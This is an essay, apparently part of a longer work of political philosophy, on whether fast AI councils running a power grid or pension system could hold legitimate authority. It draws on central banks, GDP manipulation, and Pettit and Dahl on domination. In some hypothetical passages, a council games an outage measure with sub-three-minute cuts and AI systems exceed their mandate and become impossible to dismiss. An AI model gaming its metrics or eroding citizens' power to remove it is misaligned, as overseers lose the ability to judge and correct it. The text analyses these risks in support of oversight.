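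The harm from delay should be judged against all the realistic alternatives to a fast council, not only a monthly meeting. Automatic switches already isolate faults on power networks within a fraction of a second, using settings that human engineers chose beforehand at an ordinary pace. The urgency of a fault is therefore a good reason to let machines act in the moment, but a much weaker reason to let them write the rules they follow. The council's real advantage is in handling faults that nobody foresaw, where fixed settings fail and human operators are too slow.

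The pension council can hardly use the argument. Its problems develop slowly, so a month's wait does little harm, and almost any improvement that citizens suggest would justify the delay. There may be exceptions, such as a financial crash that threatens next week's payments, and a charter could provide for them.

### What a central bank keeps

Governments have already tried something like rule by results. In many democracies, elected politicians have handed control of interest rates to an independent central bank, because they might be tempted to cut rates before an election and leave their successors to deal with the inflation. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, describes broad support for central bank independence as a fairly recent achievement that followed the rise of monetarism, the school of economics that focuses policy on controlling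 the money supply and inflation. Voters cannot dismiss the bankers, few people understand their models, and most of the public judges them by whether prices stay stable.

But the bankers rely on more than results. As Scharpf pointed out in 2003, legislation in a national democracy usually sets the bank's purposes and the means it may use. If the bank's policies stayed in conflict with what most people strongly wanted, parliament could pass an ordinary law to reverse them or end the bank's independence.

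At the Bank of England, for example, the government sets the target, which is 2% inflation. The national statistics office, not the Bank, measures inflation and publishes the figure every month. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Members of Parliament question the governor and his colleagues in public, and a governor serves a single eight-year term. In the United States, the chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year, and the president can nominate a new chair every four years. Rost thinks such delegation works because those who delegate power to a central bank can monitor it, assess its performance and take the power back.

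The precedent therefore supports the supervised version of the argument but offers little support for the other two. Central banks are also slow. The Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) each hold eight scheduled meetings a year to set interest rates, so journalists and investors have weeks to examine each decision before the next one. In this respect central banks are far more like the pension council than the grid council.

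Several of these safeguards would still suit the grid council. Parliament could limit hours without power, and an outside agency could measure outages. Officials could testify, and citizens could replace the whole council. But the public could not discuss each decision. The council's defenders can answer that this is unnecessary if the outage totals are reliable, which depends on whether anyone can verify them.

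The public could discuss the pension council's work but would not have the figures to judge it by. A change in interest rates affects inflation within a year or two, so a central bank governor is usually still in office when the results appear. It may take forty years to find out whether a pension rule works. There is also no single measure of whether pensions are fair, the way the inflation rate is a measure of price stability.

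### When the results failed

The ECB, which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has a mandate to keep prices stable. Governments agreed on that mandate unanimously, and parliaments or referendums ratified the treaty after long public debate. According to Scharpf, the bank complied with the mandate perfectly in the 2000s. By 2010 the euro was nevertheless in a crisis that threatened European integration, and Scharpf treats this as a failure of output legitimacy.

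The institutions had relied on the monetarist theory that a national economy would grow without inflation if an independent bank kept prices stable and the government avoided large deficits. The theory assumes that the bank can set an interest rate that suits that economy. Economists, most of them American, warned that a single rate would not suit countries as different as those joining the euro. European leaders went ahead, believing that trading and working together in one currency would make the economies more alike. Scharpf calls this belief a "monetarist fallacy".

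The economies grew further apart. In Germany, where inflation was low, the common interest rate was too high, and Scharpf blames it for the deep recession between 2001 and 2005. In Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy the rate was too low, so people and firms borrowed heavily and property prices rose sharply. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, credit dried up, which did the most damage where economies had come to depend on money from abroad. Unemployment rose, tax receipts fell, and governments ran up deficits. Investors began to doubt that some of these governments could pay their debts, and the interest they demanded pushed first Greece and then others towards insolvency.

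In an ordinary democracy, voters could have changed the policy. Voters could remove a German or Greek government, and Scharpf thinks they removed several, but this did not change the bank's policy. Only a treaty amendment ratified by every member state could have done that. Europeans also had no common politics in which to demand an amendment, because no Europe-wide parties competed over such choices and there were hardly any shared media in which to argue about them. National governments had previously shielded the EU by taking responsibility for the policies they carried out, which Scharpf calls legitimacy intermediation. That worked only as long as they had some part in making the policies, and they had none in setting interest rates.

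The rescue made this problem worse. Governments that needed loans had to accept detailed conditions, including cuts in public spending and changes to employment law. Before Portugal's 2011 election, Scharpf reports, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the agreed programme whatever the result. Greek governments implemented one set of instructions after another and were not allowed to call a referendum. Citizens could now see the people behind these policies, such as the German chancellor and the president of the ECB, but Greek and Portuguese voters had no way to remove them.

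In Scharpf's account, European officials blamed national governments for overspending rather than concluding that the bank had too much authority, although Ireland and Spain had cut their public debt well below the treaty's limits before the crisis. They decided that European institutions needed more power over national budgets. The European Commission gained the right to watch a set of indicators, including house prices and private debt, and to recommend corrections that could end in fines. Governments do not directly control most of these indicators. When a body bases its claim to authority on its results and those results are bad, it can blame the people it governs and ask for more authority over them.

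Scharpf wrote in mid-2012, and his is not the only reading of the crisis. He accepted that Greece partly fitted the official story, and he did not try to settle whether the rescue would work. No country has since left the euro, and several have joined. The recovery may have restored some of the bank's output legitimacy, but it came too late for people who had lost their jobs, and they had no say in the matter while they waited.

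The case is especially relevant to fast councils because the bank kept to its mandate, as we have assumed both councils do. The harm came from a mistake in the theory behind what governments had asked it to do. The pension council could make the same kind of mistake. If its charter told it to keep the fund solvent, and solvency depended on a false assumption about how long people would live or work, it could meet its target for a decade and issue 120 rules before the trouble became visible. Its officials would have 10,000 subjective years to notice the error, and perhaps they would. But if the assumption were part of their mandate, they might not think it their place to question it.

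Scharpf later argued that a failure of either results or participation can undermine the other. In *De-Constitutionalisation and Majority Rule*, Scharpf (2017) warned that a government's failure to solve problems may also destroy democratic legitimacy, as it did in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the world wars, and that measures may lose their effectiveness when they rest on an authority nobody can hold accountable. The grid council would depend on drivers leaving their cars uncharged when it asked. If enough of them decided that it had no right to ask, the network would become harder to run, and the results meant to justify the council would get worse.

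The supervised version therefore needs one more condition than the central bank model suggests. Citizens must be able to see whether the council has met its goal, and to change that goal while the change can still help them. A national parliament can rewrite its central bank's mandate by ordinary law. If the grid council kept every home within its six-hour limit by closing a steelworks whenever demand rose, the town that depended on the works would need a way to have the purpose of the limit reconsidered.

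## Can anyone tell whether the results are good?

Suppose the grid council announces after its first year that it has cut the average household's time without power from five hours to two. Citizens need four things before they can count this in its favour. First, they have to agree that hours without power are what matters. Second, they need a measurement the council does not control, because otherwise they are taking its word. Third, they need a comparison with what would have happened without the council, since two hours might be a poor result in a mild winter. Fourth, enough time has to pass for the effects to show, because a council that put off repairs could look good for years before the lines failed.

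A claim that lacks one of these may still be true. A pill may have cured a patient, but if most people with her illness recover anyway, her recovery is little evidence that the pill worked. Likewise, a council might govern very well without anyone being able to tell, and its citizens then could not know whether the argument from results applied to it.

### What each council can show

The grid council does well on most of this. Anyone can understand hours without power, and the statistics office could measure them by putting recorders in a thousand randomly chosen homes without telling the council which. If hours lost had a standard deviation of about four hours across homes, the sample average would have a 95% chance of being within 15 minutes of the national average.

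The human engineers' average of five hours may not be a fair comparison, because the council may have had better weather. Suppose a neighbouring country had the same winter, kept its human engineers and saw its own average fall from 5.0 hours to 4.5. That half hour is a rough estimate of the weather's effect, so the council accounts for about two and a half hours of the three-hour improvement. Economists call this method "difference in differences", and it assumes that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the council. A government could get a better estimate by handing over its regions one at a time, in random order, and comparing them with the regions still waiting. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because faults can spread from one region to the next.

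Any comparison also becomes outdated. Rost points out that a governing agent may change conditions so much that nobody can easily work out what would have happened without it. After ten years under the council, the country would have different power lines and more electric heating, and its human engineers would be out of practice. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar effect in pilots, whose flying skills can decline when they rely heavily on autopilot. The gap between the council and the human alternative could therefore widen even if the council had not improved.

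Some of the grid council's decisions take years to show results. If it isolates a fault badly, the effects show within hours. But postponing a repair may do no harm for ten years, and it avoids a planned power cut this year. Citizens who judged the council only by annual outages would therefore reward it for neglecting repairs.

The pension council has this problem with everything it does. A rule shows its effect after about 30 years, when people who have spent their working lives under it retire. That is 30,000 subjective years for the officials. By then, voters would have gone through seven elections, and the council would have issued about 360 more rules affecting the same pensions.

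There is also no good comparison for the rule. Other countries have different birth rates and wages, and have made different promises to their pensioners. Researchers could compare workers born just before and just after a rule's cut-off date, which might show whether it made people retire later. But both groups depend on the same fund and economy, so the comparison could not show whether the fund would have been healthier without the rule. The officials could simulate the next 30 years thousands of times, with and without the rule. However, the results would depend on their assumptions about births, wages and lifespans, and citizens would most want to detect mistakes in those assumptions.

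| What citizens need | Grid council | Pension council |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Hours without power, though people may dispute how to share them | Disputed between generations and between rich and poor |
| Measurement outside its control | Recorders in homes | Payments now, but only forecasts of solvency |
| Comparison | Earlier years, neighbours, regions not yet handed over | None for the system as a whole |
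| Time | Hours for most faults, years for neglected repairs | About 30 years |

### Why a long clean record proves less than it seems

The grid council makes about 730,000 decisions between elections. Even if none of them led to a disaster, that record would be the wrong kind of evidence that its results are good, though its supporters could claim that no human official could match it.

The decisions are not independent of one another. On a cold evening, dozens of them may rest on the same demand forecast, and if it is wrong they all go wrong together. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters:

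effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of decisions in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. If *ρ* is only 0.1 for decisions made on the same day, a day's 500 decisions provide about as much information as ten independent ones. *ρ* could be much higher for decisions made by emulated officials copied from one person, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

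Rare disasters pose a harder problem, because they may not show up in the record at all. Suppose that national blackouts strike at random, *r* times a year on average. The chance of *t* years without one is e^(−*rt*), which falls below 5% only when *r* × *t* is greater than about 3. A clean record therefore rules out only rates higher than 3 ÷ *t*:

| Years without a national blackout | Rate that the record cannot rule out |
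|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 4 | 1 every 16 months |
| 30 | 1 every 10 years |
| 300 | 1 a century |

This calculation doesn't depend on how many decisions the council makes. After four clean years it has 4,000 subjective years of experience but has been through only four winters. If the kind of storm that would defeat it comes once in 20 years on average, there is about an 81% chance that a four-year term passes without one. Citizens know from other countries that national blackouts happen much less often than once every 16 months, but humans run those grids. Citizens can't yet judge from the council's record whether it is as safe in a bad storm.

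The random audit has the same weakness. It can estimate how often ordinary decisions break the charter, but a council could pass it for years while following a policy that fails in the first severe winter. Engineers could test a fast council on thousands of simulated storms in a week and learn a good deal, but only about the kinds of storms they had thought of.

Conditions also change, partly because people react to whoever is in charge. Trivedi and colleagues argue that when an AI system exploits patterns in past data, it gives other people, institutions and AI systems a reason to behave differently, so the patterns disappear. They call this optimisation "self-undermining". In one of their imagined examples, rival AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Each system does its job, but diners are shut out of "fully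 booked" restaurants with empty tables.

The grid council could have the same problem. Suppose it pays factories to use less power when supplies are short, measured against their use an hour before. This works well for a year. Then the factories install software that predicts when the council will pay, and they run their machines hard for the hour beforehand to collect more. The council's first-year results are now a poor guide to how it will do in its third year. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* is a position paper, so it gives reasons to expect such reactions but doesn't measure how large they are. A fast council might notice the trick within a day and stop it, but citizens couldn't tell from its earlier record that it would.

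### What rulers do with figures nobody can check

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martinez tested whether governments exaggerate economic growth when nobody can hold them to account. Governments usually produce their own figures for gross domestic product (GDP), so he compared these with satellite records of each country's brightness at night. Brightness tends to rise as an economy grows, and governments cannot easily falsify the satellite records.

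Martinez asked whether a given increase in light went with the same growth in reported GDP in democracies as in autocracies. It should have, if both kinds of government reported honestly and light and output were related in the same way in both. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, published under the same title, he had data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used Freedom House's measure of democracy. Autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light. His main estimate is that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% becomes 2.7%. An economy that did this for 20 years would look about 15% larger than it was.

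The weak point is the assumption that light tracks output in the same way under every regime. An autocracy that grew by building dams and steelworks might produce less light per unit of output than a democracy that grew by building suburbs. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2018) tested such explanations, including differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the skill of statistical offices, and none of them accounted for the gap.

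The pattern of the gap is better evidence. It was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries it appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify for a programme of grants and low-interest loans, and so no longer had a reason to look poor. It appeared in investment and public spending, which are measured using the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which can be checked against household surveys or trading partners' figures. Differences in how economies use light are unlikely to explain all of this, but governments exaggerating where they can get away with it would.

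In his draft, Martinez concludes that China's figures are substantially exaggerated. Official GDP more than tripled between 1992 and 2008, but with his correction it grew to a little under two and a half times its 1992 level. Other researchers disagree. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night light to weight indicators such as bank loans, rail freight and electricity output when estimating growth. Their estimates were consistent with growth higher than the official rate. A later summary, *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated*, by Clark, Dawson and colleagues (2017), reports that since 2012 their estimate was never appreciably lower than the official figure. But they fitted their estimates to official GDP growth in the years up to 2012, so they would probably have missed an exaggeration that had been there all along. The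 estimates are better evidence against a hidden slump in 2015, which many analysts suspected at the time.

More generally, night light may not track economic output reliably enough. *Blinded by the Light?* (Roger, 2018) finds that the relationship varies substantially between countries. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) compares counties and districts in China, Indonesia and the United States, and finds that the relationship also depends on the size of the area, whether it is urban, the period and the satellite. In the United States, light was declining while GDP grew. The paper also reanalyses the pioneering study of night light and growth, and finds that light explained about 21% of the change in countries' GDP over time, not the 77% the study had suggested.

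These findings do not refute Martinez, because this variation produces his result only if it happens to differ between autocracies and democracies. They do make the 35% figure less certain, and his draft had put the overstatement in the most autocratic regimes at between 15% and 30%. Night light seems good enough to detect a tendency across many countries, but not to prove that one government inflated one year's growth.

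Our two councils publish only what is true, but citizens cannot know that from unchecked figures, and Martinez's results give them a reason to be wary. Elected governments can also be tempted to manipulate figures. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* gives the examples of Greek public debt in 2009 and Argentine inflation in 2014. Martinez's draft says an economist exposed the Argentine manipulation by collecting prices from online shops.

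Citizens could check the grid council in a similar way. Households can time their own power cuts, and a satellite would detect a large one if it was still under way when the satellite passed overhead, at about 1.30 in the morning for one of the instruments that Gibson and colleagues used. The pension council's solvency forecasts are harder to check, more like the public investment figures in Martinez's data. Outside actuaries can check the arithmetic, but there is no independent record of 2056 to compare the forecasts with.

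### Who judges the measures?

An independent measurement is useful only if it measures the right thing, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Rost suggests that auditors may lack the abilities this judgment takes, which is a problem even for people who care only about results. If only the ruler understands how the measures relate to what people value, citizens need the ruler's help to check the ruler. Rost calls this a regress and adds that such a ruler could also anticipate and shape the figures people use to assess it.

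Suppose the statistics office counts only power cuts longer than three minutes. The grid council discovers that it can protect the network by cutting power to districts for two minutes and fifty seconds, several times a night. The official total falls almost to zero, while a man who sleeps with a breathing machine wakes to its alarm every few hours. The officials may sincerely believe that short cuts do no harm, because the measure that citizens gave them leaves short cuts out.

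However, the man with the breathing machine knows that something is wrong, and once he points out the fault in the three-minute rule, anybody can see it. Rost's argument concerns an agent far more capable than any human institution. He calls the difference in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work. A council that is merely fast need not reach that point. It would find the flaws in a measure long before the statisticians did, but it could explain each one in a paragraph, and an honest council would do so if the charter required it.

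Speed still gives the council an advantage. If the statistics office revises its measures once a year, the officials have a thousand subjective years to learn what counts, and their practice may gradually come to fit the measures even if nobody intends it. The office could keep some measures secret until the year was over, so that the council could not aim at them. It could also ask a random sample of households each month what had gone wrong and let them answer in their own words.

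The regress has more force where people cannot experience the result. Suppose the council cuts off power to 50,000 homes for two hours and says that this prevented a national blackout. Human engineers could check whether the danger was real by simulating the evening on a model of the network, though this might take weeks. They would have to take the council's word only if they could not understand the model. That would be rare with a council that is merely fast, but perhaps normal with AI systems whose reasoning no human could follow.

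People can sometimes check results without understanding how they were produced. The workings of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, were a trade secret, but Rost reports research finding that it did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. Outsiders could test it because it predicted events they could count for themselves. But people cared about more than accuracy, and another investigation found substantial racial disparities in its predictions, which a test of overall accuracy could have missed.

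### What no measurement settles

Suppose the grid council supplies four million homes, a tenth of them in the countryside, and has two ways of arranging repairs. Under the first, homes in towns lose 1.5 hours of power a year and homes in the countryside lose 6, an average of 1.95. Under the second, every home loses 2.5 hours. Both keep to the charter's six-hour limit. The first plan is better on average and the second is fairer to people in the countryside. Data from recorders, satellites or auditors can't settle which result is better, because people may agree on every figure and still disagree about that.

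Almost every important question about pensions is of this kind. Raising the retirement age by a year may keep the fund solvent, but it takes more from manual workers if they die younger. Standards also change while citizens wait for results. A rule that assumed one earner in each household could look sensible when the council issued it and unjust 30 years later, even though it had done what the council predicted.

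Measurement can still narrow these disputes. Some people may oppose a later retirement age because they believe employers won't keep older workers on, and evidence could change their minds. Others would oppose it whatever the evidence. Surveys could measure how many people hold each view, but somebody would still have to decide whether a large group with a mild preference should prevail over a small group with much to lose.

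Disagreement about which results are good would weaken a fast council's claim to legitimacy, even if all its figures were correct. Rost cites Scharpf for a similar point about the EU, which depends almost entirely on output legitimacy and so is in a fragile position whenever people contest its outputs. An instrumentalist such as Arneson could reply that a result can be good whether or not people agree that it is. That may be true, but a council that relied on this argument would be asking citizens to accept its standard for a good result as well as its figures.

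### When citizens can check a claim from results

Citizens could check a council's claim to rule by results under these conditions:

- They or their representatives choose the standard before the results come in, including how to share benefits and losses.
- People whom the council cannot appoint, pay or instruct collect the figures, and a second source, such as households' own records, can contradict them.
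- The government arranges the comparison before the council takes over, for example by leaving some regions under human engineers, because it is difficult to reconstruct one later.
- The results arrive while citizens can still change the council's goals or dismiss it.
- The record includes severe conditions, or realistic tests of them, and nobody treats a run of quiet years as proof against a storm.

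The grid council could meet all of these for ordinary power cuts. For rare disasters, it could offer only tests, and citizens would have to judge how far to trust those tests.

The pension council could meet the first two in part. In place of results, it could publish dated predictions that could prove wrong, such as that a new rule will raise the average retirement age by three months within two years. If the age did not rise, citizens would have good reason to doubt the council's 30-year forecast. If it did, they would know only that the council had been right about two of the 30 years.

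## If the results were known to be good, would that be enough?

Suppose two countries each have a grid council that has run the electricity network for twenty years. Each council has made about 3.65 million decisions, none of them improper. Recorders in people's homes confirm the outage figures, regions that kept human engineers did worse, and both networks came through several severe storms. In one country, citizens can dismiss their council by a majority vote, although they have never done so. In the other, the founding charter appointed the council permanently, and nobody has the authority or the means to remove it.

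If the council that can be dismissed has a better right to rule than the permanent one, its past results can't be the reason, because both have the same record. Anyone who thinks a good record is enough must accept that they have an equal right to rule. An instrumentalist such as Arneson doesn't have to accept this, because his test also covers what a government will do next, and even twenty years without a national blackout can't rule out an average of one every seven years or so.

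### What makes the council the boss?

The permanent council's supporters might argue that it should run the grid because it knows best how to do so. The philosopher David Estlund called this kind of argument the expert/boss fallacy in a 2006 online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). Knowing what to do doesn't by itself give someone the right to make others do it. People usually choose to follow a doctor's advice, but as Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, most have never consented to the government that rules them. He added in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he meant the question seriously and that some bosses could answer it satisfactorily.

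In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund proposes that rulers must be able to justify their authority to the ruled in terms "beyond qualified rejection". A mistaken objection can still be qualified, but some objections don't count, such as a man's complaint that an arrangement fails to make him king or gives too much power to the fairies. Even if someone is wrong to deny that the pope is a moral expert, she is neither crazy nor vicious, so nobody may rule her on the ground that the pope knows best. Estlund grants that some people know better than others and would act for the public good, so his objection to rule by experts would stand even if the experts were better or kinder.

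A verified record answers some objections. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts normally lack general political authority because citizens find it no easier to tell what an expert's directives require than to judge the reasons themselves. That hardly applies to the grid, where an instruction about when to charge a car is easy to follow. But a citizen could still reasonably doubt that the permanent council will do as well in the next twenty years, or object that officials who never leave should not decide how town and country share the power cuts. Estlund does not say exactly which objections qualify, but neither of these resembles the one about fairies.

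Estlund also reports an exception that Aristotle allowed. If one person were so much wiser than everyone else that consulting them would gain nothing, he ought to rule, and it would be ridiculous for the others to claim authority over him. Speed alone does not put a council in that position, since officials with centuries to think still missed something that the man whose breathing machine woke him every few hours knew.

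Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people too. A panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff mostly prevents the majority from bossing consumers around. He argued that if it is arrogant to give orders because you know better, it must be more arrogant to give them when you don't. Thomas Mulligan similarly argues that objections like Estlund's would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, on Bet On It, reports a different reply from Jason Brennan. Brennan says that the fallacy requires treating expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power, and that his own argument is that uninformed and irrational people should not vote.

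Caplan and Mulligan show that democracies also have to answer Estlund's question, but that does not answer it for the permanent council. Brennan's argument does not answer it either, since taking votes away from bad voters would not show that a council nobody can remove should have the power instead. The citizens of the other country can say that they keep their council in office and could dismiss it. Those who lose a vote on dismissal may not find this very satisfying. But the permanent council can point only to its record, which is where the argument started, and to a decision voters made twenty years ago.

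### The kind master

A slave whose master is kind and lets him do as he likes is still a slave. The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit used this example in an interview with Persuasion to explain the idea of freedom in a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts a person as dominated if another agent can interfere in her choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. He imagines an employer who could fire his workers for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers are still not free, because they speak only with his permission.

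On this account, domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs or moving house. A council that can switch off a family's heat and light can affect many of these liberties. Pettit holds that a collective body can dominate people just as an individual can, so a committee of software minds could too. The complaint against the permanent council is about the power it holds, so twenty years without abuse don't answer it.

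Any government has this kind of power, and Pettit's remedy is for citizens to control it together. They choose who serves or oversee the appointments, and anyone can challenge officials' actions in the courts, in the media or on the streets. People who dislike a decision should then have good reason to regard it as tough luck. A family that lost its heating, for example, should have reason to think the rules would have led to the same cut even if no official had wished the family ill. The permanent council might pass this test on an ordinary day if it obeyed a court that reviewed its decisions. But it would be obeying by choice, since nobody could do anything if it stopped.

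Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit is answering, thinks people's real objection is to standing below somebody else. He holds that only individual, natural persons can make others inferior, and that ranking a citizen below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. On this view, a permanent council of AI systems would make nobody inferior, provided that no group of people directed it. Emulated officials are harder to place, because a copy of a person may be a person but is hardly a natural one. Pettit thinks the more prominent complaint against a master is about his power, not his rank, and someone whose heating depends on a machine she cannot stop would have that complaint too.

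Kolodny also argues that the remedy recreates the problem, because a people strong enough to check the state could dominate any of its members. Pettit answers that citizens are more like a team with a few ready-made plans than like an agent that can plan whatever it wants. Drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, a ballot on whether to keep the council gives voters no way to tell it to cut off a village they dislike.

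An instrumentalist has a simpler explanation for why the dismissible council seems better. People want to be able to remove a good council in case it turns bad. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democracy in general on similar grounds, as the system least likely to let one class, group or person take control. If this is the whole explanation, the power to dismiss matters mainly because it protects future results.

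Suppose everyone knew that both councils would always do equally well. An instrumentalist would probably see no difference between them, but Pettit would, because he distinguishes the worry that somebody will interfere, which shrinks as interference becomes less likely, from the worry about being in somebody's power, which remains however unlikely interference is.

The answer seems to depend largely on where the certainty comes from. If the permanent council will never do harm because its officials are good, the objection to the kind master still applies. If the switches physically prevented it from cutting off any home for more than six hours a year, it would have no power to do so, and that objection would disappear. Rost suggests that such structural limits might replace citizens' control, if anyone could make them strong enough. Nobody could be certain of a real council's goodness, so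 in practice Pettit and the instrumentalist both have reason to prefer the council that can be dismissed.

### Equal votes and unelected judges

Citizens who accept every figure about power cuts may still disagree about whether a repair plan that favours the towns treats people in the countryside as equals. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, thinks that such disagreements are permanent, and that people therefore need a way of deciding that everyone can see treats them as equals. An equal say does this, because even a farmer who loses the vote can see that his ballot counted for as much as anyone else's. If the permanent council imposed the same plan, even for excellent reasons, he would have to trust that it had shown him equal concern.

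Christiano thinks democracy is valuable in itself, but only under certain conditions. He compares it to pleasure, which many people value for its own sake even though they see no value in a sadist's pleasure. If a legislature barred one blameless citizen from voting in an election or two, its decision would have no authority, however large the majority.

But democracies already obey unelected judges, and an instrumentalist can ask why a council should be different. Christiano thinks a court may strike down laws if it reliably catches the ones that clearly violate people's equal standing and lets the others through, and he regards this as primarily an empirical question. So he accepts that results can justify an unelected body, but he still thinks something is lost, because it would have been better if the legislature had made the right decision itself.

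Judges are a weaker precedent for the permanent council than they first appear. Christiano would limit them to protecting democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, whereas a grid council decides which streets lose power. Citizens can also overrule judges if enough of them agree. In December 1970 the United States Supreme Court held that Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 for state elections. Just over six months later, the states had ratified a constitutional amendment that lowered it.

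The instrumentalist can also agree that equality and control matter, but add that other things sometimes matter more. Many people would give up their country's vote on the grid if that were the only way to avoid a blackout that would kill thousands. But the two councils have the same results, so there is nothing to weigh against the citizens' vote. The reply works only if the power to dismiss a council would make the results worse, for example because voters would throw out a good council over a rumour.

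Citizens might dismiss a good council by mistake, but they would have to do so often for the power to dismiss to do more harm than good. Suppose a council that went wrong would leave each household without electricity for an extra 300 hours a year, and mistakenly dismissing a good council would add three hours. If both harms last equally long and citizens reliably remove a bad council, the power to dismiss does more good than harm unless citizens are more than a hundred times as likely to dismiss a good council as the council is to go wrong.

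### What is left of the case against guardians

Robert Dahl objects to rule by "guardians" for more reasons than that nobody has yet proved fit for the job. In an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he describes guardians as people who have the moral and practical knowledge to achieve the public good and the will to pursue it. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds three arguments in Dahl's work: no elite knows moral truth better than other people do, an elite that did know it would not act on it unless the people controlled it, and only the people can say who belongs to the elite.

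The arguments about knowledge and control concern human ignorance and vice, which a better ruler might not have. We assume both our councils are honest, and their twenty years of good service show that they know how to run a grid, though not that they know how to share power cuts fairly. Rost observes that if a superintelligent system did know enough, the case against guardians would have to rest on its more fundamental arguments.

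The argument about who chooses the guardians still holds, because it does not depend on their faults. However good a council is, somebody has to decide that it is the one to trust. In the country with the permanent council, voters made that decision once, twenty years ago, when nobody now under 38 was old enough to take part. Slater argues that delegating decisions to AI need not undermine a community's autonomy as long as the community can authorise them, perhaps by a vote, and can get an explanation of them. A single vote is weak authorisation for people who were children when it was held. Shaveko rejects all three of Dahl's arguments, and questions universal suffrage, because he thinks governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. Even if he is right about the skills, people would still have to decide who has them.

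Dahl's *On Democracy* (1998) also lists ten advantages of democracy. Six are fairly ordinary good results, such as protection from cruel autocrats, personal freedom, prosperity and peace with other democracies. A good enough council might help provide them. The other four, self-determination, moral responsibility, human development and political equality, are harder for a ruler to provide on citizens' behalf.

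Moral responsibility is the clearest case. Dahl asks how people can be responsible for decisions they cannot control. If the permanent council let frail people go cold in order to keep factories running, its citizens would be victims or bystanders. If they could dismiss the council, they would have to answer for leaving it in office. Dahl makes a similar point about self-determination. Someone who loses a vote may still freely choose to live under the voting process because she thinks it fairer than any alternative. People who live under the permanent council may approve of it too, but it governs them whether or not they do.

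The other two advantages give less support to Dahl's case. He says democracy develops people's ability to look after their own interests and take responsibility, a claim he calls highly plausible but unproved. If it is true, an instrumentalist can count it as one more good result. His case for political equality starts from the principle that a government must give equal consideration to everyone's good and interests. A conscientious permanent council could do that, so this principle alone does not show that citizens must rule.

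An instrumentalist might add that warm homes are worth more than the moral experience of being responsible for power lines. This is persuasive for a single grid, since citizens would still be responsible for schools, taxes and wars, but less so as the number of councils grows. Rost describes how that growth could happen without anyone seizing power. A legislature sees that a system does its first job well and reasonably gives it another. In a crisis the system goes beyond its mandate, and the legislature approves this afterwards because it worked. Each step may be democratic, but citizens eventually have little left to decide.

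### Dismissing a council the country depends on

So far, the dismissible council has had the better claim because its citizens could remove it. But they have never tried, and Rost warns that a formal power to override a ruler is not enough if people cannot use it in practice.

To use the power, citizens must first notice that something is wrong. They would notice long blackouts, but not a repair that the council had put off for ten years. They must then be able to act together. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a people keeps its tyrant in power by paying his taxes and obeying him, so it could bring him down by stopping. Pettit thinks this is a mistake, because each person obeys expecting the others to obey too, and they have no shared plan for stopping. Similarly, the people under the permanent council might overload the network by charging all their cars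 at once, but nobody can count on the others to join in, and those who did would be the first to lose electricity.

A dismissal clause provides a plan. It can specify who calls the vote, who counts it and who switches the machines off. If it doesn't also specify who runs the grid the next morning, citizens may be just as stuck. They gain by dismissing a council only if its replacement does better, so the worse the replacement, the worse the council can become before anyone has reason to vote it out. Suppose the council currently leaves each household without power for two hours a year:

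| Who could take over | Hours without power in the first year after dismissal | How much worse the council could get before dismissing it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who still run part of the network | 5 | 3 hours |
| Engineers who have practised only on simulators | 12 | 10 hours |
| Engineers borrowed from a neighbouring country | 60 | 58 hours |
| Nobody | No working grid | Almost without limit |

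The council doesn't have to plan any of this. If it does its job well for twenty years, the country may stop training engineers because it seems wasteful to pay people for work the council does better. By then citizens can dismiss the council only on paper, and they are hardly better off than those under the permanent one. Better results can therefore weaken the citizens' power to dismiss the council, which helped make it legitimate.

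A country could prevent this by leaving some homes to human engineers, though those homes would get worse service. If the engineers kept a tenth of homes, and those homes lost five hours a year instead of two, the national average would rise by only 18 minutes. Regions could take turns so that the same people did not always have the worse service. The country could also switch the council off for a day each year to see what happened. If no minister was willing to allow the test, citizens would have reason to doubt that they could dismiss the council.

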